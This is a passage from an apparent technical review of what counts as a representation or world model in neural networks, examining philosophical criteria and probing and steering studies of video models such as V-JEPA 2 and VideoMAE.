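Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia data and found that recent models did not continue the trend reported by Huh and colleagues on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the captions were responsible, because they are short and often describe little of the picture. With careful human descriptions, the correlation between a language model's score on a broad knowledge test and its similarity to DINOv3 was 0.66 across 21 models, compared with 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clarity and relevance seem to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test had no significant relationship with similarity to DINOv3.

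Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their result concerns the coarse kind of agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. On well-described photographs, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, while models of the same modality scored about 0.5. CLIP scored lower than the separate models, even though it was trained on image-text pairs. This is less surprising given that the measure compares two lists of neighbours, one from each modality, and never an image with a caption. Shifting all the images away from all the texts would leave both lists unchanged, so a high score is compatible with a large modality gap and does not show that the models share a direction.

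#### Moving a direction between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) comes closer to testing for a shared effect. It uses the J-lens to find, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. For image classifiers, it finds a vector for each category instead. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligned the vectors of different models.

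The researchers then took a word's vector from a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to some of the image patches inside a vision-language model. The vision-language model reported a different object in that part of the picture, but not elsewhere. A direction from a model trained without images thus had the appropriate effect on how another model described an image. However, vision-language models usually pass their image patches to a language model, which produces the answer, so part of the agreement may be between two language models rather than between text and images. Repeating the intervention on a vision model that never learned from text, and measuring the change in that model's own predictions, would separate these possibilities.

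## Definitions of a representation and of a world model

A video model could meet any one of these criteria for a ball's direction without representing the direction in a strict sense. Several proposals therefore combine criteria. Some define when an internal state represents a property, and one defines when a network contains a model of the world that produced its data.

### Information, use and error

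*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes an experimental test for each of three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. By these conditions, a layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

The test for information is a probe that predicts the property well. The test for use is an intervention that replaces the activations $h$ with altered ones, $a(h)$. It has to make every plausible probe $q$ for the property less certain,

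$$H\big(q(a(h))\big) > H\big(q(h)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities that the probe outputs. Probes for other properties must give almost the same predictions as before. If the network's output then gets worse, the network was using the information. Amnesic probing comes close to this, but it only guarantees the result for linear probes. It can also disturb other properties, such as the part of speech of a neighbouring word.

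The test for error changes the activations so that the probes' predictions move towards the correct label. If this improves the model's output, the original activations were wrong. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the encoded part of speech to "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

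The information a state carries and how the model uses it are not enough to determine what the state represents. Suppose a unit in a video model is active for dogs and also for a bush shaped like a dog. It could be a dog detector that responds to the bush by mistake, or a detector of dog-like outlines that responds correctly in both cases. A record of when the unit is active fits both descriptions equally well. The response to the bush is an error only if the unit's function is to detect dogs.

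Harding's test for error suggests how to tell whether the unit represents a dog or only a dog-like outline. If the unit leads the model to predict that the bush will walk out of the frame, turning the unit down should improve the prediction, which would mean the unit misrepresented the bush as a dog. If later layers use the unit only to fill in hidden parts of outlines, turning it down would make the prediction for the bush worse, and "dog-like outline" would be the better description. Sometimes no intervention can change one property without changing the other, and Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which one the network represents.

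The answer also depends on the task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are, and takes as given. The training loss is a natural measure for a predictive model, but many models are trained in several stages with different objectives. The same activation could be an error for a robot that has to avoid dogs but harmless for a model that only fills in missing patches.

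### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third condition. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.

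Harding thinks correct representations should explain a system's successes and misrepresentations should explain its failures. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and someone whose map is accurate only for the highways will do fine by staying on them. Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, since a map of Toronto should help explain a trip between any two points in the city.

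The map examples are a stronger objection to Harding's reason for the condition than to the condition itself, which only requires that error be possible. The highway map is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives down them. Yetman's four conditions also do not settle the bush example, because the unit carries information about both dogs and dog-like outlines, and the model's behaviour is related to both.

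Chalmers takes a position between the two. In a footnote on Harding, he suggests that any adequate theory of representation should allow for the possibility of error, but that this possibility doesn't help determine what a state represents. This seems right about the bush, where the unit's job determines its content and the possibility of error follows from that.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates Harding's conditions and makes the third easier to meet. Under its version, a researcher must be able to cause an error by patching in activations from another input, so that the model mistakes what it is processing, whereas Harding's test is to correct an error the model made by itself. Almost any direction that affects the output would pass the easier version, so it adds little to the condition of use.

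### Effects on behaviour and on later stages

"Use" is ambiguous. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort concepts of representation from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At the first, any state that carries information is a representation. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it.

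The levels differ in whether a representation can be wrong. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded the same way to faces and outlets, then at the first level it would represent "a face or an outlet" and could not be wrong. Error becomes possible once the area has a task, such as identifying other people.

Actual use can mean an effect on outward behaviour or an effect on other parts of the system. Brain cells may hold something in working memory that never becomes relevant, so it affects the memory system without affecting any action. A video model could work out a ball's speed and pass it to later layers even when the hidden patches contain only grass, so Harding's test would find no effect on the output for that clip. Harding also worries that backup mechanisms could cancel an effect before it reaches the output, and suggests measuring the effect after each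 later layer.

Measuring an edit's effects inside the model makes it easier to detect that the model uses a state, but it also makes false positives more likely, because skip connections automatically carry any edit forward. The effect also has to match what the state supposedly represents. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke could change how a frog catches prey, but not because the damage carries information about prey. Researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain controls this response, but they still disagree about whether that part represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

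Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels because each suits different research. For example, Level 3 can miss states that will matter only after further learning. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, they asked researchers which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they relied on in publications. Some had a higher level in mind than the one they relied on in publications, but nobody had a lower one. This may be one reason why readers so easily take a probing result as a claim about what a model uses.

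### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A list of represented properties can leave out how those properties are combined. If a red ball rolls left and a blue ball rolls right, features for red, blue, left and right may all be active, and the same four would be active if the balls swapped directions. Chalmers calls the search for such features conceptual interpretability. He argues for propositional interpretability, which means identifying complete claims, such as "the red ball is rolling left", and the system's attitude to each.

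Attitudes matter because a system can treat the same claim as a fact, a goal, a probability or a supposition. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70. Chalmers counts even these states as "generalized propositional attitudes", so he doesn't have to decide whether a machine has a mind.

Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Current methods are far from this. A probe needs labelled examples for each claim and does not obviously extend to goals, while sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Chalmers sees a partial step in work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to match names with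 countries. This let them read out claims such as "Greg lives in Italy".

The problem of identifying attitudes also arises in video models. V-JEPA 2's predictor and target encoder output the same kind of vector. A probe that finds "ball at the left edge" in such a vector does not show whether the model has processed video of a ball there or only predicted one. Researchers can tell because they know which network produced the vector.

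### Maps between the world and the network

Li and colleagues' definition of a world model starts from the world rather than from a single property. It uses a set of maps, which they illustrate with the "sentiment neuron". In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best methods of the time.

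| Symbol | Meaning | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The world | The reviewers, including their emotions |
| $\alpha: W \to X$ | Observation | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| $X$ | Input | The text so far |
| $f_1: X \to Z$ | First part of the network | The calculations up to the neuron's layer |
| $Z$ | Activations | The activations of that layer |
| $f_2: Z \to Y$ | Rest of the network | The remaining calculations |
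| $Y$ | Output | The next character |
| $M$ | World model | The writer's sentiment |
| $\varphi_1: W \to M$ | Simplified description of the world | Sentiment as judged by people |
| $g: Z \to M$ | Readout | Looking at one neuron |

The activations *contain* a world model if, for every state of the world $w$,

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi_1(w)$$

In words, reading the neuron while the network processes a review gives the same answer as asking people about the writer's sentiment. Real networks satisfy this only approximately. $g$ and $\varphi_1$ must also come from sets of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise one could pick any $g$ and define $\varphi_1$ as whatever $g$ outputs, so every network would contain a world model.

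A world model is *learned* if no function $u$ of the input that is as simple as the readout $g$ satisfies $u(x) = g(f_1(x))$. The readout for the sentiment neuron uses one number, so the equally simple functions of the input use one character. No single character indicates whether a review is positive, so the neuron easily meets this condition. A much stricter test would compare the neuron with a weighted sum of word counts, with positive weights for words like "excellent" and negative weights for words like "refund".

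It is *emergent* if no simple function of the output recovers it either. The neuron meets this condition because the probabilities for the next character do not directly indicate the writer's sentiment. In a network trained to predict star ratings, it would not meet the condition, because the task itself would require encoding sentiment. Emergence here does not mean sudden appearance during training.

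To be *causal*, the world model has to determine some aspect of the output. If $\psi$ measures this aspect, here the sentiment of the text that the network generates, there must be a function $\varphi_2$ such that

$$\psi\big(f_2(z)\big) = \varphi_2\big(g(z)\big)$$

On ordinary reviews, the equation could hold by coincidence. The network might also store sentiment somewhere else and use only that copy, and the neuron would still match the generated text. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no input produces. Radford and colleagues had done this by fixing the neuron's value while the network generated text. The text was negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. Later researchers questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction, though Li and colleagues consider those later results unclear.

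A *causally complete* world model determines the entire output, so that $f_2(z) = \varphi_2(g(z))$. The sentiment neuron is far from complete, since knowing that a review is positive is not enough to predict its next letter. Li and colleagues expect complete models only in networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as modular addition.

Finally, a world model is *local* if the equations hold only for part of the world. For example, the neuron may track sentiment in product reviews but nothing recognisable in computer code. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

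None of the six terms requires a network to compute the effects of actions. A video model could contain a world model of where a ball is without being able to compute what would happen if someone pushed it.

### Structure that the data already contain

The first of Li and colleagues' two warnings about the word "learned" concerns co-occurrence counts, which record how often each pair of words appears close together. "Snow" appears more often near the names of northern cities, so a weighted sum of a city's counts gives a rough idea of its latitude. GloVe's developers compared their method, which turns words into lists of numbers, with principal directions taken directly from such counts, and the simpler method came very close to matching GloVe. It needed only a few leading directions, which makes the result more interesting than a weighted sum of the full counts that happens to fit. Finding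 that a language model encodes places and dates along straight lines therefore does not by itself establish that the model learned much more than the counts.

The formal definition does not fully address this warning. A language model receives one text at a time, and a single text does not contain the co-occurrence counts for the whole training set. A map of cities based on those counts could therefore pass the test for being learned and still require only shallow learning. The same applies to a model trained to predict the next frame of a video. Taps appear near sinks and wheels appear near roads, so activations that group these things may reflect little more than which patches occur together. A fair comparison would apply PCA to a table of patch co-occurrence counts and check how much of the grouping it reproduces.

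The second warning concerns information inside a single input. Takens's theorem, which Floris Takens published around 1980, applies to systems whose state changes by a fixed smooth rule. If $n$ numbers describe the state and an observer records only one number at each step, under mild conditions $2n + 1$ successive records are enough to form a smooth copy of the state space, with a different point for every state.

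A light on the rim of a wheel that turns 10° per step is filmed so that only the light's height is visible. The height is 0.5 at both 30° and 150°, so the angle can't be determined from one frame. One step later, the height is 0.64 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. Plotting each height against the next one gives a closed loop with exactly one point for each angle. Finding this loop in a network's activations would not be enough to show that the network had learned about the wheel, because the loop is already present in the pairs of successive frames.

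For a model that predicts the next frame, the comparison therefore has to use the same window of frames that the model receives. A probe on one frame cannot read a ball's velocity, so almost any network that processes several frames will seem good by comparison. With two frames and a plain background, weighted sums of pixels give the horizontal and vertical components of the velocity, $v_x$ and $v_y$. If "simple" means linear, a network cannot count as having learned these components. It could still count as having learned the speed, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$, because speed is not a weighted sum of pixels. Takens's theorem guarantees that the window contains the state, but not that the state is easy to read from it.

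Ease of reading is a matter of degree, whereas the definition gives a yes or no. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a graded version by measuring usable information beyond a baseline. If $B$ is the baseline, here the stacked frames, the extra information that the activations $Z$ provide about a property $S$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid B, Z)$$

where each term is the lowest loss that a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can reach. The result is zero if the activations add nothing that those probes could not already get from the frames.

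The emergence condition is awkward to apply to next-frame prediction because it excludes anything that is easy to read from the output. The predicted frame shows where the ball will be, so the ball's position does not count as emergent. Its velocity can count, because it cannot be read from a single frame. A JEPA outputs learned encodings. If training makes direction easy to read from them, direction stops being emergent, even though nobody put it into the task.

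### A lookup table that plays perfectly

A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by storing each possible sequence of moves with the resulting board. Li and colleagues use this example to explain why they do not infer a world model from perfect performance. It seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

Surprisingly, the table does contain a world model by their basic definition. Suppose its activations consist of one number per stored sequence, with a one for the current sequence and zeros elsewhere. Since each sequence has its own weight, a linear readout can assign any board to any sequence. The further conditions are what exclude the table. Let $x_{k,s}$ be 1 if move $k$ was on square $s$ and 0 otherwise. Square $s$ of the board, with $+1$ for the first player and $-1$ for the second, is then

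$$b_s = \sum_{k \text{ odd}} x_{k,s} - \sum_{k \text{ even}} x_{k,s}$$

The board is a weighted sum of the moves, so the table has not learned it. The board is not emergent either, because the program outputs a board.

A lookup table for Othello would be harder to exclude. Discs change colour during the game, so no weighted sum of the moves gives the board, and if the table outputs only legal moves, different boards can give the same output. The table would be far too large to build, but in theory it would contain a learned and emergent world model. It would also pass a swap test, since copying in the activations for another sequence produces that sequence's legal moves.

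Two checks used in probing can detect such a table. First, a probe trained on some sequences would fail on the others, because the weights for those sequences were never trained. Second, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first part of the network with a random function, much like a control task, and checking whether a readout still works. The table's readout would work equally well if the sequences were assigned to rows at random. The table also fails Harding's condition of use, because no intervention can change the encoded board without changing the encoded order of moves.

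Some critics of language models describe them roughly as look-up tables. Yetman's main argument against this view is that a table cannot go beyond its entries. For example, a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 does not contain 13 × 12. The Othello model did equally well after training on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, and 99.98% of its moves were legal. Yetman also cites an experiment in which a language model received sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names and had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when the researchers rotated all the codes, which made every pair unfamiliar but preserved the relations between the colours, and 13% when they shuffled the pairs randomly.

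A looser kind of lookup table can generalise. Suppose a translation program sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program translates it as *chaton*. Yetman replies that the stored groups are themselves representations of features of the input. This is reasonable, but it means that looking up and representing differ in how a system groups its inputs, which accuracy on new cases measures only indirectly.

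### Computing on encrypted values

A lookup table makes information easy to read but does no calculation that would count as a model. Lampinen and colleagues describe the opposite case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A simple version for addition works with two-digit numbers and drops any hundreds. Adding a secret 61 to 27 hides it as 88, and adding a secret 50 to 5 hides it as 55. The sum of 88 and 55 is 143, or 43 without the hundred. The secrets add up to 111, or 11 without the hundred. Subtracting 11 from 43 gives 32, the correct sum of 27 and 5. If someone picks new secrets at random each time, neither 88 nor 43 reveals anything by itself. Fully homomorphic schemes also allow multiplication, so they can perform any calculation built from addition and multiplication.

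A network could in principle encrypt its input, calculate with the encrypted values and decrypt the result in its last layers. Every intermediate result would be present and would affect the output, but no simple probe could read it. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the middle layers would contain no world model of those results. Under Harding's definition, the answer depends on which probes count as plausible stand-ins for the later layers. Those layers include the decryption key, so a probe modelled on them could succeed where a linear one fails. Baker and colleagues similarly say that an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it.

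Interventions would work better than probes for finding an encrypted variable. If two runs use the same key, copying the encrypted value from one into the other changes the output as if the unencrypted value had changed. A researcher with a hypothesis about the calculation could therefore locate the variable without being able to decode it.

Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that trained networks encrypt their activations. Computing on encrypted activations is too slow for many practical uses, and they think such computational demands may help push learning systems towards simpler formats. Still, a video model could use a ball's mass in its calculations even if no linear probe can read it.

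### Who decides what is simple

To apply these definitions, the researcher must choose a set of simple readouts for Li and colleagues' definition and a set of plausible probes for Harding's. Harding bases the choice of probes on the rest of the network, so if the later layers are linear, the probes should be too, but says that how to choose them is not fully settled and remains an open problem.

Baker and colleagues clarify the choice by asking whether the user of a representation is the whole system, one of its parts, or a scientist outside it. If the user is the next layer of a transformer, "simple" means computable by that layer, which is a fact about the network. Ten layers can compute much more than one, so the answer depends on how many later layers count as the user. If the user is the scientist, "simple" means easy to fit and understand, and a linear probe may be a good choice for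 reasons unrelated to the network.

The other choice concerns the world, where Li and colleagues suggest restricting $\varphi_1$ to functions that a person can reasonably understand. They admit that this set is vague. People can often recognise a grammatical sentence or a toxic comment without being able to define either. The practical solution is to use human labellers, but they have limits too. Someone who labels reviews sees only the text, so they label a paid reviewer's false enthusiasm as positive, and the neuron probably treats it the same way. The evidence therefore supports a model of the sentiment that the text expresses, not of the writer's state of mind.

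Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no choice of this kind can be neutral, because how good an explanation is depends on the concepts people start with and what they want to use it for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser description than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They also think mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

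If the conjecture is false for some networks, restricting $\varphi_1$ to what people understand would hide the problem. A video model might track a quantity that predicts how cloth folds but that nobody has a word for. Under this restriction, the model would not count as a world model today, but the unchanged network would qualify if someone later found a clear description of the quantity.

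## Motion and physics inside video models

Several groups have looked for physics inside V-JEPA, partly to explain its behaviour. In February 2025, its developers tested it on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos in which objects sometimes do impossible things, such as vanishing, changing shape or jumping to another place. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that V-JEPA identified the impossible videos with nearly 98% accuracy, while a model that predicts pixels did only a little better than chance. TechTalks' *How AI learns intuitive physics from watching videos* (2025) identifies the pixel model as VideoMAE-v2 and adds that two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also performed close to chance.

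The test needs no probe, because it uses the model's own prediction error. The encoder processes the frames up to time $t$, the predictor outputs encodings for the frames that follow, and the researchers compare these with the encodings of the real frames:

$$\text{surprise}_t = \big\lVert P(E(x_{\le t}), \Delta) - \bar{E}(x)_{>t} \big\rVert_1$$

An impossible event should cause a larger prediction error than its possible counterpart. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* offers a simpler explanation for the larger error. An object that teleports also breaks the low-level statistics of motion in natural video, so the error could rise even if V-JEPA encodes nothing about objects. To separate the two explanations, the researchers flipped videos from IntPhys and a similar benchmark left to right, turned them upside down or altered them in time. In an upside-down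 video, balls fall upwards, but edges move as smoothly as before.

Surprise is a property of the model's output, so it gives no indication of which activations produce it.

### The Physics Emergence Zone

Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 to distinguish physically possible from impossible IntPhys videos, using matched videos that differ only at a single "breakpoint" frame. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, then rose to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the network. The rise came at the same depth for vanishing objects, changing shapes and broken trajectories. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

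The researchers call this stretch the Physics Emergence Zone. "Emergence" here refers to depth in the network, not to Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be hard to read from the output. The name may be too specific. Probes for object counting, image classification and action recognition showed no such jump, but a probe for shuffled frames did, and detecting shuffled frames does not require physics.

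The team also trained a new predictor on each layer of the Large version and measured its prediction error on impossible events. The middle layers gave the best results, but even the first layer did well, probably because the predictor did the missing computation itself. So the zone marks the depth at which a simple probe can detect the difference, though a more powerful probe can detect it in much earlier layers.

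On the rolling-ball clips, speed and acceleration magnitude were readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only in the zone. The input may explain part of this difference. The amount of change between two frames grows with the ball's speed, wherever the ball is. Reading its direction requires knowing which side gains ball-coloured pixels and which side loses them, and averaging over patches discards that information.

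Patches in early layers contained traces of motion direction, but in a form tied to their position. Between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, probes began to decode direction accurately from single patches. At about the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. This is better evidence than the jump in accuracy alone that the form no longer depends on position, because a probe cannot pass this test by learning a separate rule for each position.

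The pattern also appeared in CLEVRER, a data set of videos with several moving objects, but much more weakly. The probes' $R^2$ for individual objects peaked at about 0.35, compared with 0.97 for the single ball.

### Are direction and plausibility separate?

A physics engine, the program that simulates motion in a video game, stores each object's velocity once and reuses it for every calculation. If V-JEPA 2 worked like that, its encoding of direction should help distinguish possible from impossible events. Joseph and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by their direction probes and their IntPhys probes. The average angle between them was 69 to 75° across most of the layers after the jump, and only 7 to 13% of the IntPhys subspace lay within the direction subspace. They concluded that the model does not reuse direction for the IntPhys task.

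Those figures are what two unrelated subspaces would give. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has, on average, a share $k/d$ of its squared length inside a given subspace of $k$ dimensions. At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, which corresponds to an overlap of 13% and an angle of

$$\arccos\sqrt{136/1024} \approx 69^\circ$$

In the last four layers, Joseph and colleagues counted 400 dimensions for direction. The overlap rose to 39% and the angle fell to 52°, again matching the values expected by chance from the ratio 400/1,024. They report this match and take it as support for their conclusion.

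However, a model could compute plausibility from direction and still produce this result. Suppose a ball moves left or right, with direction $a = \pm 1$ before the breakpoint and $b = \pm 1$ after it, and a reversal is impossible. The variable for impossibility is then

$$v = -ab$$

If all four combinations are equally common, $v$ is uncorrelated with both $a$ and $b$. A network that computed $v$ from the two directions could store the result anywhere, including at right angles to them. The measurement is therefore evidence that a plausibility probe does not read the direction subspace of the same layer, but it cannot rule out that an earlier step used direction. In the version published at ICML, Joseph and colleagues argue more broadly against compact state variables like those of a physics engine.

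### Blocking local attention

The two properties become readable at the same depth, so they might depend on the same attention heads. Some heads in these layers attend mainly to nearby patches, while others attend over longer ranges. To test whether the local attention matters, Joseph and colleagues set attention to nearby patches to zero in these layers, rescaled the remaining attention, and measured what probes could still read.

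| Attention removed in the zone | Direction ($R^2$) | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

The combined condition made direction almost unreadable but barely affected image classification, so it did not break the network as a whole. This result is good evidence that attention in the zone helps make direction readable.

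The evidence that direction and plausibility rely on the same mechanism is weaker. Removing attention within three time steps reduced IntPhys to chance but left direction at 0.83, whereas the combined condition damaged direction far more and IntPhys less. The combined condition did more harm to direction than either of its parts, so "local" presumably includes every patch that was close in space or close in time. Removing attention to all of these would cut about 42% of the connections between patches. Removing an equal number of distant connections would test whether closeness matters.

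### Steering what a probe reads

In the feed-forward steps at the end of the zone, most neurons respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. Layer 0 neurons don't show this pattern. The ring comes partly from the analysis, because the researchers fitted a sine and a cosine to each neuron's responses and recorded its preferred direction as an angle, which would place neurons on a circle in any network. The quality of the fits and the contrast with layer 0 are more informative than the ring itself.

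Changing activations only in the plane of this circle did not effectively change the motion direction that a probe decoded. Joseph and colleagues then used a method close to amnesic probing and found that motion direction remained readable until they had removed roughly 40 to 50 activation directions in the zone. Steering along a single probe's directions left an average error of over 80° from the target, while steering along all the removed directions reduced it to under 0.5°.

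If the steering probes also measured the result, the 0.5° error is small by construction, because the procedure solves for activations at which all those probes output the target angle. A fairer test in the appendix used 240 clips to build the intervention and 103 others to train a separate probe. Measured with that probe, steering with 20 probes reduced the error from 82.9° to 11.9°.

Even the fairer test does not support the claim that direction needs dozens of dimensions. Let $y = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and let $C$ be the covariance between the activations and $y$, a table with 1,024 rows and two columns. If $Q$ removes the two dimensions that those columns span, then

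$$\mathrm{Cov}(Qh,\, y) = QC = 0$$

and the best linear probe on that set of clips can do no better than guess the average. Removing two dimensions is therefore enough, provided they are the right two. A probe's weights usually point elsewhere, so some of the signal survives each round of removal, as in the earlier example of singular and plural sentences. The number of rounds is an upper limit on how many dimensions one has to remove, and it can be much too high.

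Steering works the same way. If $\mu_\theta$ is the average activation of clips with direction $\theta$, a linear probe that is correct on average satisfies $W\mu_\theta + b = y_\theta$, so adding $\mu_{90} - \mu_0$ to the activation of a clip with direction 0° changes the probe's output by exactly $y_{90} - y_0$. This one vector would move any such probe's reading to 90°. The need for dozens of coordinated changes may therefore come from steering along probe weights rather than from V-JEPA 2 itself.

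The researchers took all these measurements with probes at the layer they altered, so the rest of the network did not affect the results. The measurements show that the intervention changes the information about direction that probes can read. Only a test on the predictor's output could show whether V-JEPA 2 uses this information to fill in hidden patches.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) runs into the same difficulty with VideoMAE. Alam trained a probe on 288 IntPhys videos and added its weight vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to every patch at layer 5. The estimated probability that a video was impossible rose to 1 or fell to 0, depending on the sign of $\alpha$. But the same probe supplied both the vector and the estimate. Adding $\alpha v$ to every patch shifts their average by $\alpha v$, so a large enough $\alpha$ forces either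 answer, regardless of what the network computes.

Alam also added the vector at the other layers one at a time. Adding it at layers 0 to 5 changed the measurement at layer 5, but adding it at layers 6 to 11 did not. This cannot show where the model handles physics, because a change at layer 6 or later cannot affect a measurement at layer 5. The probe was only 70.1% accurate at layer 5 and 69.8% at layer 0, so there was little sign of a jump in accuracy with depth. This fits Joseph and colleagues' finding that smaller VideoMAE-v2 models lack a reliable jump.

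### Two uses of "state variable"

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that V-JEPA 2 encodes motion as "a causally functional latent variable". The experiments used the same Large encoder and 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. Probes identified the direction of motion with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. Removing the subspace for motion direction at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions in the latent space. The ratio was 54 in the Huge version, but only 5.3 on real videos from the Kinetics data set.

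Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "state variable". For Joseph and colleagues, a state variable in the physics-engine sense is compact, separate from other variables and shared between tasks. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* uses the term for a part of the activations whose removal has a large, specific effect. An encoding can easily meet this second, looser definition and fail the first. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* describes its own subspace as distributed over 57% of the latent dimensions, which does not seem compact.

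The 57% figure is hard to compare with Joseph and colleagues' dozens of dimensions. The averages for eight motion directions can differ along at most seven dimensions, so 57% cannot be the size of a subspace built from those averages alone. It may instead be the share of individual activations that a probe relies on, and a single direction in activation space can involve all 1,024 activations.

Subspaces with only moderate alignment (0.35) retained almost all the causal effect (0.99). If two rather different subspaces work equally well, neither is the only place where the network stores direction. This agrees with Joseph and colleagues' account of redundancy and with the algebra above, since many subspaces can capture the same readable signal.

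The two studies differ on depth. An accuracy of 96% at layer 4 is hard to reconcile with direction becoming available only at layer 8. However, the studies used different clips, and choosing among eight directions is a different task from predicting an angle. A probe on the average of all patches can also combine some of the early traces of direction. A more careful statement of Joseph and colleagues' claim is that single patches begin to carry direction in a position-independent form at about layer 8.

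The 43-fold effect is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but its interpretation depends on which output was measured. The study intervened on the frozen encoder, whose output is another set of activations. If the effect was measured with a later probe, the change could simply have carried forward through the residual stream. An effect on the predictor's encodings of hidden patches would show that V-JEPA 2 relies on direction in the task it learned.

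### When a language model reads the encoder

In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) measured an intervention by its effect on behaviour. They connected the successor model V-JEPA 2.1 to a language model that answers questions about videos. After ordinary training on captions and questions, a linear probe on the encoder's activations identified which of two playback speeds was faster, or whether they were equal, with 86.7% accuracy. The language model scored 33.7% on the same items, where chance is 33.3%. The information also passed through the module that connects the two networks, where a probe still scored 83.5%.

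*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with direction. Most of the video language models it tested were near chance at judging whether an object moved left, right, up or down, and prediction biases explained most of the better scores.

Kim and colleagues then added training examples made by speeding up, reversing or otherwise altering the same clip, so that the model could not find the answer from the scene alone. Accuracy on the speed items rose to 92.8% after the same number of training steps. When they removed eight directions associated with speed from every visual token in the finished model, accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. It was 97.2% when they instead removed a random subspace that held the same share of the activations' squared length. Performance on general video questions fell about equally in both cases.

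This is the clearest test of use among these studies, because it measures the effect on the language model's answers and uses a random subspace to control for the amount removed. On unfamiliar speed ratios, however, the same removal lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 91.5%, so the language model has other ways to work out speed. The test also covers only the language model, which learned to rely on speed after special training. V-JEPA's own predictor might rely on something else.

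### Other objectives and harder tests

Comparing encoders can show how much of a finding depends on the training objective. Kim and colleagues tested whether a probe could recognise that a clip was running at half speed. Chance was 50%, and the probe scored 81.2 to 84.7% on two sizes of V-JEPA 2.1, 76.8% on VideoMAE and 73.5% on SigLIP, an image-text model that processes each frame separately. Separate frames and their order are therefore enough to achieve most of V-JEPA's gain over chance.

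The encoders differed more in whether a change of speed moved the activations of every clip the same way. If $d_j$ is the shift for clip $j$ and $y_j = \pm 1$ is the direction of the change, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[y_j d_j] \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert d_j \rVert^2}$$

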